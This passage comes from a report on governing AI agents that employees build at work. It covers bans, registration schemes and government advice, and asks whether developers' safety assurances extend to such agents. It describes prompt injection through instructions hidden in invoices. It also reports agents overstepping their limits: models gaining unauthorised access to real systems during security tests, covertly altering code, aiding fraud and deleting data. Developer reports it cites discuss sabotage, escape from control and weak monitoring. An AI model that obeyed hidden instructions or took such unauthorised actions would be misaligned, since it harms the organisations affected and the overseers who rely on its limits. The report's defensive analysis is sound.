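They recommend starting with a trial on a small group, without pop-up windows, so that the company can measure false alarms and finish its list of approved tools before it interrupts anyone. Before the trial, the company would have to tell staff about the monitoring and, where the law requires it, consult their representatives. After the trial, it would probably make sense to show each person one notice per unapproved agent, and another only when the policy changes or the agent is still there some weeks later.

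## Bans, approved alternatives and registration

When a company finds the clerk's invoice agent, it can forbid it, offer an official tool for the same job, or ask the clerk to register the agent so that the company can approve it with limits. Many companies combine these policies. Almost nobody has measured how well any of them works, and most of the evidence concerns chatbots rather than agents.

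### Samsung's restriction and its end

In the spring of 2023, Samsung Electronics employees put confidential material into ChatGPT. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, reported that one uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written. This was not shadow AI, because Samsung had allowed ChatGPT. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, point out that the leaks came within about twenty days of that decision.

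On 1 May 2023 Samsung told staff that they could no longer use generative AI programs for work, and that they could be fired for breaking its security policies. It soon added that the ban was temporary. The company promised to make its own tools for translating and summarising documents, and later encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house AI platform.

The restriction lasted about three years. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that Samsung's consumer device division would let employees use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026. The division chose them after a pilot with 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. The chip division, whose code had leaked in 2023, had not yet set a date. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and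 Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, and for the device division worldwide. Codex is an agent that writes software, so staff can use it to make agents of their own, and OpenAI suggests that non-technical staff use it to build internal tools and automated workflows.

Samsung said it ended the ban to let employees choose the tools that suited their work and to adopt AI faster. Those reasons don't show that the ban failed, and there seem to be no public figures on how many employees ignored it or how many were content with Gauss. The products had also changed. In 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, whereas the version Samsung bought comes with data protection and controls for administrators. The ban may have been a reasonable stopgap until Samsung could buy something safer.

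### A model in which bans fail by definition

Bello and Hastings make a stronger claim, that prohibition leaves an organisation's risk close to what it would be with no policy. They built a mathematical model of "bring your own AI", meaning employees' use of personal AI accounts for work. The model ranks organisations on five levels, from "prohibition" at the bottom to "optimised" at the top.

One of its main measures is a gap index, roughly the share of AI risks against which an organisation cannot enforce its rules. With rounded numbers, the formula is:

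gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *c*)

Here *c* is the share of seven kinds of security control, such as web filters and leak-detection software, that the organisation uses. An organisation with all seven has a gap of 0.77 × 0.1, or about 0.08. Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written ban with none of the seven, so *c* is zero and the gap stays at 0.77.

The result therefore follows from the definition. Employees do not appear in the formula, so a ban that everyone obeyed would get the same score as one that everyone ignored. The starting gap of 0.77 also rests partly on the assumption that organisations can enforce only a quarter of what existing AI frameworks cover once staff use personal accounts. Bello and Hastings tried values from 15% to 40%, which gave starting gaps from 0.86 down to 0.63, but no value could have made a written ban look effective.

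They call the model directional rather than empirical, and list among its limits that a single researcher coded the 30 publications behind it. Others who cite the work can leave out these caveats. For example, Canale and Soulis write that the model "finds" prohibition leaves risk near the baseline, and use it to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

A ban backed by a web filter would have one of the seven controls, and the same formula would put its gap at about 0.67. Any other single control on the list would produce the same figure, whether or not it stopped anyone from reaching a chatbot, so the model can't show whether a technically enforced ban works.

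Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case in which an employee of an American community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network would not normally stop an upload from a personal device, but tighter access might, because the employee first had to obtain the customer data.

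### The organisation that blocked early

The best evidence for a ban comes from the CSIRO interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues. The only operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise. The timing may have mattered, because staff at another organisation were already using ChatGPT before it introduced its first policies, and a manager there said that "the inertia of that has continued".

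But this claim comes from one organisation and rests on what its managers could see. They might have reported the same thing if staff had moved to their phones. Others in the study worried about this. One pointed out that people can photograph their screens, and another said of personal devices that "we can't see it at all".

Several organisations therefore preferred to watch what staff did and talk to them about it. This also takes work, because somebody has to decide which alerts matter, and one organisation counted more than 1,300 from its leak-detection software in a month, or about 60 per working day. The only system that all the organisations blocked was the Chinese company DeepSeek's, on government advice. Blocking one product causes little disruption when staff have a dozen others.

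Agents may be easier to block than chatbots in one respect. The company can do almost nothing to stop the clerk from photographing an invoice and asking a chatbot about it on a private phone. But an agent that checks the mailbox every morning needs a lasting connection to it. If the company allows only managed computers and approved applications to connect, an agent on a private phone or an outside service cannot reach the mailbox. A script on the clerk's work laptop still could, because it can use the clerk's own login. The OpenClaw bans that mentioned only work devices did not cover agents running on other devices.

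### What approved tools replaced

Many of the organisations in the CSIRO study offered an official alternative, most often Microsoft Copilot. Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that such tools reduced the risk but that unapproved use continued, particularly where staff found the official tool limited in function or hard to get. These accounts included no figures on unapproved use before and after an official tool was introduced. One manager said that people with a common tool will "use shadow AI less", but this was probably a forecast, since that manager was still waiting for Copilot.

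Staff can use a public chatbot for free, but the company has to pay for every licence. If it buys licences for only a tenth of its staff, the rest have no approved alternative, and one participant warned that limited availability raises the risk of people turning to unapproved tools.

Some organisations blocked public tools only after the official one was available. This seems the best order for most employers, because staff then have an approved tool to switch to. But confidential documents go to public services in the meantime, so a company with very sensitive data might reasonably block first, as Samsung did.

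A chatbot is also a poor substitute for an agent. Some of the organisations had switched off the agent features in their approved tools, so a clerk there would still have to send every reminder by hand. If an organisation leaves those features on, the clerk can build the agent in an approved tool, but nobody may review it. One manager said that staff were using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed. Training did not fill the gap, because the courses that many of the organisations required on generative AI and sensitive data rarely dealt with shadow AI.

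### How a registration scheme could work

Registration is based on the assumption that employees will build agents and that many of these will be worth keeping. There is no standard registration scheme, but a company could put one together largely from measures in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

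The employee spends about ten minutes filling in a form about what the agent does, which product it runs on, what it can read, what it can change or send, who receives the results, and who owns it. The owner is a named person, with a deputy who takes over if the owner leaves.

The answers determine the agent's risk tier. The tiers should depend on facts that somebody can check, because builders have the same reason as spreadsheet owners to describe their work as unimportant. The owner's manager could give same-day approval to an agent that reads ordinary internal data and writes only to a few named colleagues. One that writes to customers or reads personal files would go to a security reviewer. One that can move money, delete records or change other people's access would need a full review and a test on copies of the data.

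An approved agent then gets its own account. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, with its own keys and the minimum access its task requires. With a separate account, the company can tell from the logs whether the clerk or the agent sent an email, and can switch off the agent without locking out the clerk.

Every approval also has an expiry date. Two weeks before it, the owner gets a message asking whether the agent is still useful and whether anything about it has changed. If nobody answers, the account stops working. If the agent gets a new tool, a new data source or a wider audience, the owner has to fill in the form again without waiting for the expiry date.

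As with spreadsheets, ranking agents by risk makes the workload manageable. If employees register 300 agents in a year and a full review takes two days, reviewing them all would occupy nearly three people full time. If 270 of them need only a ten-minute check and the other 30 get a full review, the work would take one person about 66 working days.

The table applies the scheme to the reminder agent and to a second agent that handles payments.

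| | Invoice-reminder agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Reminds managers to approve invoices | Pays invoices that managers have approved |
| Tier and reviewer | Low: the clerk's manager | High: finance and security |
| What it can read | The invoice mailbox and the list of approvers | Approved invoices and suppliers' bank details |
| What it can do | Email people on the list of approvers | Prepare payments to suppliers already on file, up to a limit |
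| What a person must do | Approve each invoice, as before | Release each payment |
| Expiry | After a year | After three months |

The reminder agent's main safeguard is the limit on its email tool, because telling the model to ignore instructions hidden in an invoice is not a dependable defence. If the tool accepts only the approvers' addresses, those instructions can't make the agent email the company's invoices to a stranger. They could still lead it to produce a misleading reminder, so managers have to look at the invoice before they approve it.

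The obvious way for a fraudster to exploit the payment agent is to send an invoice with a new bank account on it. The agent must therefore be unable to edit suppliers' details, and the person who releases the payment needs to see them in the bank's own system rather than in the agent's summary.

A separate identity is not enough to make a payment agent safe. The agencies give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checked the agent's permissions only when it was first deployed. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Narrow access and repeated reviews would have helped more here than a separate identity.

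### Whether employees would register

A registration scheme can fail because nobody fills in the form. A clerk whose agent already works on their own login faces a delay and possibly a refusal if they register it. The scheme has to offer something in return, such as a paid model key, a connection to the accounting system or help when the agent breaks. An amnesty for existing agents would also help, since few people will report themselves for breaking a rule.

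The agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register, and comparing the register with the agents actually running. This helps enforce registration, but only for agents that a system can recognise as agents. A script that uses the clerk's login may be indistinguishable from the clerk in the mail system. Registration therefore depends on the searches described earlier and on some blocking.

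No organisation appears to have published results from such a scheme for agents. A few of the CSIRO organisations had something similar. One let staff apply for exceptions if somebody accepted the risk, and another gave its units "freedom within boundaries". Neither reported how many people applied or what went wrong. A company could produce useful evidence quite cheaply by publishing three numbers before and after it introduced registration: how many agents its scans found, how many of those were on the register, and how long employees waited for a decision. If a scan found 50 agents and 35 of them were registered, managers would know the scheme was missing 30% of the agents the scan could see.

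### What governments advise

The main advice in the May 2026 guidance behind much of this design is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They should also consider solutions that need no agent, including dropping a process that isn't worth doing. By that standard, the clerk's company might ask whether a fixed program or a weekly list of unpaid invoices would work just as well.

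Taken literally, the advice would rule out the payment agent. But the same document recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for "high stakes actions", which makes sense only if some organisations will use agents for more than low-risk tasks. A company could follow both parts by letting the agent prepare payments and having a person decide whether to make them, as in the table.

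In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while trying to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't approved this and the agent couldn't undo it. An employee who installs an agent at work is probably thinking more like a consumer than like a security team, so such advice may reach people whom corporate guidance does not.

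The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on 20 August. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarised it as telling organisations to limit agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down. DIGIT reported that the advice is interim and that the agency is preparing formal guidance to replace it. In September the agency said organisations should aim to reduce shadow AI, not eliminate it, because they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Infosecurity Magazine quoted it as recommending open dialogue about which tools staff want, along with clear limits on how they use them.

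The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. In February 2026 its cyber security centre asked for comments on a proposed project about how organisations should identify agents, establish whose authority they act on, limit their access and record their actions. The proposal was for a demonstration and set no requirements. It included adapting existing standards, such as OAuth. This could eventually help with the clerk's script, if mailboxes and other systems began to require software to identify itself as an agent acting for a particular person.

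In January 2026, Singapore released a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents. It asks organisations to assess an agent's risks and limit its powers before they deploy it, make people accountable for it, add technical controls, and prepare the staff who will use it.

All this guidance is easiest to follow for an agent that the organisation has chosen to deploy, because nobody will carry out most of the recommendations for an agent that the organisation does not know about.

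### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on "deployers", which it defines as people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority, other than for personal purposes. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services. An employer that deploys a high-risk system must put trained people in charge of overseeing it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell employees before using it on them. The EU has moved to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

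An agent that a recruiter builds to rank job applicants is very probably high-risk under the Act, even if it took an afternoon to make and runs on the same product as an invoice-reminder agent, which is not high-risk. The employer could also have to meet the stricter duties of a "provider", because the Act can treat an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the provider of a high-risk system. Those duties include a risk management process and technical documentation, which a recruiter working alone is unlikely to have prepared. This is a good reason to include a question on the registration form about whether the agent helps to make decisions about people.

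Data protection law applies to far more agents, since mailboxes and customer lists contain personal data. Under the GDPR, an employer that uses an outside service to process such data needs a contract limiting what the service may do with it. If an employee signs up to an agent service with a private account, the employer has no such contract. The employer must also keep the data secure and assess high-risk processing in advance, whether it involves agents or the monitoring of staff.

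### Responsibility for an agent nobody knew about

An organisation will often be responsible for a shadow agent even if its managers did not know it existed. In a 2023 case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined for breaches of the GDPR committed by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did not know about them. A clerk who uses an agent to chase the employer's invoices is clearly acting in the course of the employer's business.

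The court also held that a fine requires intent or negligence. An employer that let any outside application connect to its mailboxes and never told staff the rules would struggle to deny negligence. One that had blocked unreviewed connections, offered an alternative and searched for agents would have a better defence, and regulators consider such precautions when they set a fine. An unenforced ban probably helps less, because it shows that the employer knew about the risk.

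An employer may not be liable when an employee acts against it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court found that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge against the company. The court's reasoning would fit an employee who used an agent to steal customer records better than it fits the clerk.

The AI Act is less clear, because it is arguable whether an employee who uses a banned agent does so under the employer's "authority". The employer could cite the ban, and a regulator could answer that the employee was doing assigned work with the employer's data. No court appears to have settled the question.

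Unregistered agents also make it harder to respond to a breach. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a registered agent has leaked customers' details, the company can look up its owner, access and logs on the first day. If the agent is unregistered, the company may spend most of the 72 hours finding out that an agent was involved.

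## Whether model developers' safety assurances cover employee-built agents

A reviewer with many registration forms to check might hope that model developers have already done part of the work. The clerk's invoice agent probably runs on a model from a large developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies publish long accounts of how they tested their models and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Evidence and claims of this kind make up a safety assurance.

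A reviewer can learn a lot about a model from its developer's safety assurances, but developers rarely test the agents that other people build on their models. The most detailed assurances are also about catastrophes, whereas an employer whose clerk has built an agent mainly has to worry about misdirected emails and deleted files.

### What Anthropic's documents cover

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports tests of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and describes faults in its behaviour. It also plans to publish a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses both the models and the safeguards around them, and rates the overall risk.

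The February report covers four risks: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by models with access to important systems, and research so heavily automated that it speeds up dangerously. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It deals with lesser harms elsewhere, for example in its usage policy.

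The next edition came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Roughly, Anthropic counts a model as misaligned if its processing includes something that could affect its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the August edition at length, points out that this definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. In February, Anthropic had still listed "more innocent mistakes" among the possible causes of sabotage.

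Most of the invoice agent's possible failures would be mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS is harder to classify, since the agent guessed wrongly but also did something drastic that nobody had asked for. Either way, it was far from a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. The August report sets out eight ways misalignment could lead to one, all of which Mowshowitz lists. They include corrupted safety research, models that escape Anthropic's control, and sabotage inside other AI developers or major governments, but none concerns harm to an ordinary employer.

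In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic makes one claim about customers' use of its models, that catastrophic harm from external usage is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report spends about a page on this claim and about six on the main claim, which is about use inside the company. Anthropic can monitor its own staff's agents much more closely than its customers', and in February it acknowledged that it knew less about how others used its models.

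### METR's review

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on how well the safeguards or training worked.

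They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly limited. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR changed some details but none of its conclusions.

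A rating based on a model's limited abilities offers an employer little reassurance. A model may be much too weak to sabotage an AI company undetected but still able to email a price list to the wrong supplier. Abilities also grow with each new model, so such a rating goes out of date quickly.

### Which safeguards reach the clerk's agent

A developer's assurance is based on tests of the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The developer may also monitor how people use the model. The developer leaves other decisions to the customer, such as which files an agent can open and who checks its work.

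A developer's safeguards can be missing on some routes to its models. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it described these filters as part of its protection. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million.

An employee can reach a model in three main ways. They can use the developer's own product, such as the Claude or ChatGPT application, or the programming interface (API), as the clerk's script would. They can also download a model that its developer has published and run it on a work computer.

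| | Developer's product | Programming interface | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned in training | Present | Present | Present, unless somebody retrains the model |
| Developer's filters | Normally on | Some may be off | Only if the user adds them |
| Approval prompts and sandbox | Often built in, though users may be able to switch them off | Only if the builder adds them | Only if the builder adds them |
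| Monitoring by the developer | Possible | Possible | Impossible if the model runs on the user's own machine |
| Choice of tools, data and access | The user, within the product's limits | The builder | The builder |

Many agents combine these routes. OpenClaw, for instance, puts another organisation's program between the user and the model, and the user chooses the model. A low-code tool works in much the same way, but its vendor may add filters and logs. To assess either, the reviewer would need to know what the model developer provides, what the program adds and what the employee has switched off.

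### The argument that safety does not travel

In March 2024, before most office agents existed, Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument against relying on tests of models. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary note about an urgent deadline, with the harmful part on the linked page. The person who asks a model to write the email doesn't have to show it that page. A developer would have to stop its model from writing any emails to make sure it never wrote a phishing email.

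Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and thought their argument applied "less strongly" to accidents. The clerk isn't trying to trick anybody, so any harm would be accidental. But a model that lacks context can cause accidents too. In the earlier budget agent example, neither the spreadsheet nor the question indicated that the head of marketing wasn't supposed to learn a colleague's salary.

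For agents that employees build, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer's assurance rests on tests of particular configurations.
2. Employees change the instructions, tools, data and access, and sometimes the model.
3. Some risks depend on what employees change.
4. Therefore, the assurance does not show that the resulting agent is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is limited, because an agent that no assurance covers may still be safe, just as an unchecked spreadsheet may be correct.

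### What developers have tested

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only four had system cards about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, a buyer had at best a document about the underlying model.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and details of safeguards. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Business workflow platforms, which include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

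An empty entry does not prove that a developer ran no tests, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what developers told them. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index is now almost a year old, and some developers have probably published more since. It also covers only products that work with little set-up, so it could not have included a home-made script, which nobody except the builder is likely to test.

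ChatGPT Agent is an example of a tested configuration. It runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with limited network access for its command line, and prompts the user to approve sensitive steps such as purchases. Its system card covers invented facts, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round its rules, among other things. An employee who uses ChatGPT Agent unmodified is using something close to what OpenAI tested. But a clerk who uses a script to send invoices to an OpenAI model has neither the virtual computer nor the approval step, unless the clerk builds them.

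### What travels with the model

Tests of the model are still relevant to the clerk's script, because a model's training affects its behaviour in every agent that runs on it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. Cullen added that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

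Cullen's position fits employee-built agents well. If a developer trains its model to resist instructions hidden in documents, every agent built on that model gets some protection. Without that training, each builder would have to deal with the problem alone, and most of them probably wouldn't try. Almost all the agents in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one improvement can reach many agents.

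An employee-built agent can inherit faults from the model it runs on. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested models from several developers as agents in high-stakes simulations. In some cases the agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show what models can do in difficult situations, but not how often an office agent would do such things.

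The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

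That is about one run in five, but the rate should be far lower for an agent that sends invoice reminders, because it isn't trying to break into anything. The fault behind the behaviour matters more for employers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, a trait the company says it had described in earlier system cards. A developer's safety assurances can therefore include useful warnings. A reviewer who has read that a model tends to do too much to finish a job has good reason not to let it delete data or make payments.

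Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An employee who tells an agent that it is working on test data can be wrong in the same way. Anthropic had transcripts to search, which an employer may not have for a shadow agent. It found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth until August.

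### What employees change

The second premise is true of some employees much more than others. Many install a product such as Claude Code and keep its default settings, including the developer's built-in limits and prompts. But they still supply the task, the files and often the passwords. The developer can test how its product handles files in general, but not how it handles the files on a particular company's shared drive.

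The clerk could change any part of the invoice agent, and each change leaves the reviewer with a different amount of usable evidence.

| What changes | Example | What the developer's tests still show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The clerk tells the agent to send reminders without asking first | How reliably the model follows instructions in general |
| Tools | The clerk adds a tool that makes payments | How well the model uses tools, but not what this one allows |
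| Data | The clerk connects a mailbox to which strangers can write | How well the model resisted hidden instructions, if the developer tested this |
| Access | The agent runs under the clerk's own login | Nothing about what the login opens |
| Model | The clerk switches to a cheaper model | Nothing, unless the tests covered the new model too |

A change of model is easy to miss. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. After a switch, the agent keeps its name, tools and access, and the clerk's colleagues may notice only that its emails are a little shorter. But if the reviewer approved the agent based on one developer's system card, that card describes a model the agent no longer uses.

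### Risks from the model and risks from the set-up

The third premise is clearly true of the cases described so far. The Vercel breach came from a permission an employee had granted, and the salary leak in the budget example came from an uploaded file and a shared link. At the other extreme, a model that invents a due date can mislead the clerk however the agent is set up.

The risk from prompt injection depends on both how often the model obeys hidden instructions and how many it receives. Suppose a model obeys one in every hundred instructions hidden in invoices, and a fraudster sends the company 200 such invoices. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model obeys at least once is about 87%. With a model that obeyed one in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 18%, which is much lower but still not safe.

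What happens next depends on the clerk's choices, such as whether the agent can email anybody or only the managers on its list. The model's developer could run its own tests to measure how often the model obeys, but it could not know which email tool the clerk would connect.

Responsibility is also divided on the platforms where employees build agents. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with the software company HubSpot's builder as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it. The business cannot inspect the model, while the platform cannot foresee every way the agent will be used. On several such platforms, including those of Zapier and Salesforce, safeguards are generally optional modules, so the decision to add one may fall to an employee who does not know about prompt injection.

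### Election answers through two interfaces

A dispute over chatbots and the American midterm elections offers a rare chance to compare a developer's product with its programming interface. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

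Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results from the web version.

Anthropic's response supports the general argument, since it means that people who build on the interface may not get all the protections that the application's users have. The non-profit's reply suggests that the missing safeguards did not explain most of these errors. "Comparable" leaves room for some difference, so the exchange doesn't settle how much the safeguards help. It does show why a reviewer shouldn't assume that only the interface is unsafe, since the application may make the same errors.

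The problem was known well before these elections. In 2024, election officials and other experts rated half of the answers from leading models as inaccurate. They had also tested the models through developer interfaces, which they wrote do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots (*AI doesn't have all the answers*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). They considered the test worthwhile anyway because other companies build services on those interfaces. That reason is even stronger today, when a script can email a wrong answer to 500 people before anyone reads it.

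### When agents would undermine an assurance

If the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk is low is no less accurate, because the claim does not cover that agent. An employer that took the claim as a statement about its own agents would be mistaken. Staufer and colleagues warn of this mistake when they write that regulators and buyers may get false assurance from documents that deal only with the model.

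Employees' agents would undermine a model developer's safety assurance only if they made one of its claims or assumptions false. This could happen in at least three ways.

Employee-built agents can reveal a fault that the developer's tests missed. If many builders found that a model quietly deleted files to finish its tasks, a system card that reported no such tendency would need correcting. The developer can learn of the fault only if somebody reports it, and an employee who isn't supposed to have an agent has a reason not to report it.

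An assurance can also rest on the assumption that a safeguard is present wherever people use the model. The missing filters on contractors' chats weakened such an assumption, although the gap was on Anthropic's side and involved no shadow agent.

The third way concerns how much people supervise models. In its February report, Anthropic considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models could not do complex work reliably and people closely reviewed all of it. It considered such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Each unsupervised agent doing important technical work brings the world slightly closer to the second situation. Unapproved agents at a ministry or a rival AI company would matter most, because Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe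 includes sabotage in both places.

A model developer's safety assurance almost certainly doesn't cover an ordinary company's shadow agents. But those agents do little to make the assurance false, so this is a remote concern for such a company.

### One harmful error in 100,000 actions

Even a very reliable model can cause frequent trouble when enough people build agents on it. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, each with one agent that takes 50 actions a day, such as sending an email or changing a file. Together the agents take 500,000 actions a day. If they make one harmful error in every 100,000 actions, the company can expect five harmful errors a day, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days.

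No single employee would see errors this often. One agent takes 12,500 actions a year, so its builder would expect a harmful error about once in eight years. Nearly nine out of ten builders would get through any given year without one. Those builders could all truthfully report that their agents worked well, while the company would have to deal with five incidents every day.

Builders can't confirm such a low error rate by testing either. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a builder would have to observe about 300,000 actions without a harmful error. At 50 actions per working day, that would take 24 years. The company's agents together take 300,000 actions in less than a day, but the company can use this evidence only if it knows about the agents and records what goes wrong.

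The rate in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for employees' agents. The errors may also not be independent. If thousands of agents run on the same model and read the same misleading document, they may all make the same mistake on the same morning. The average could still be five a day, even if weeks pass with almost no errors and then several hundred happen at once.

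Five errors a day may be an improvement, since 10,000 employees doing the same 500,000 tasks by hand would probably make more than five harmful mistakes. But a person about to send the payroll file to a customer may notice the name in the address line, and someone who does send it will usually make that mistake only once before somebody complains.

How much harm the errors do depends largely on what the agents can access. Suppose nine in ten of the agents can only send reminders to colleagues, and errors are spread evenly among all the agents. The company would have a serious error about every two days, and the other errors would be nuisances. A model twice as reliable would halve both kinds of error. The company could halve the serious errors again, without the developer's help, by limiting half of the agents with wider access to sending reminders.

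### Testing the agent itself

The direct way to fill the gap is to test the agent the employee built. Most public evaluations test the model instead, according to Staufer and colleagues, who recommend testing the tools an agent actually uses. Valere's trial of OpenClaw on an old computer was a small test of an assembled agent. Its results would not fully apply to another user's OpenClaw agent, which may have a different model, different skills and months of stored memory.

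For the invoice agent, a useful test might take an afternoon. The reviewer copies 50 old invoices into a test mailbox, hides instructions in 20 of them and replaces the email tool with one that saves messages to a file instead of sending them. After running the agent, the reviewer checks whether every reminder went to the right manager, whether any message contained information from another invoice, and whether the agent tried to do anything besides send reminders. The reviewer also checks what else the agent's login can access.

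A test with 20 hidden instructions would catch a badly designed agent but not a rare fault. Even if the agent ignored all 20, the true rate at which it obeys such instructions could still be as high as 14%. The reviewer should therefore limit the email tool even if the agent passes. The developer's system card helps with rare faults because a developer can run thousands of attacks on a model, while the reviewer can run only a few dozen.

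With little extra work, developers could make their evidence more useful to employers by listing which safeguards apply to the application and which to the programming interface, and by publishing the same tests for both. A clerk's employer could then see which safeguards it would have to add. It would still have to test the access and tools that the clerk chose, and repeat the test whenever the clerk or the provider changes the model.

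## What spreadsheet history predicts about agents

Tests show how an agent behaves now, but not what to expect once staff have built thousands of agents and some of the builders have left. The nearest precedent is four decades of spreadsheets and other shadow IT. That history is a fairly good guide to how organisations will lose track of agents, but a poor guide to how agents will fail.

### The cases side by side

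| Case | Who built it | What it could change | Whose access it used | How the problem came to light | Harm | Would prior approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's risk model | A mathematician in the office whose risk it measured | A risk figure | Staff pasted in the data by hand | Staff reviewed the model after deciding to drop it | Understated the risk of a portfolio that lost $6.2 billion | No, reviewers had approved it |
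| Public Health England's case files | The agency's own staff | Which cases reached the dashboard and the tracers | The agency's | Staff noticed after about a week | Tracers got 15,841 cases late, which probably cost lives | No, it was an official system |
| OpenClaw on work computers | An outside programmer, though employees installed it | Almost anything its user could change | The employee's | Security companies searched for it, and some employees mentioned it | Malicious skills infected users' computers, with no confirmed loss at a named employer | Partly, since a refusal might not stop use at home |
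| Vercel | Context.ai, though an employee connected it | Whatever the employee's grant allowed | The employee's, through an OAuth grant | Investigators traced a break-in | An attacker read customers' passwords and keys | Probably, if an administrator had refused the permissions |
| Budget agent (invented example) | A finance employee | Very little, since it mostly answered questions | None needed for the uploaded file | It might never come to light | A colleague learns a salary | Probably, if the reviewer had opened the file |
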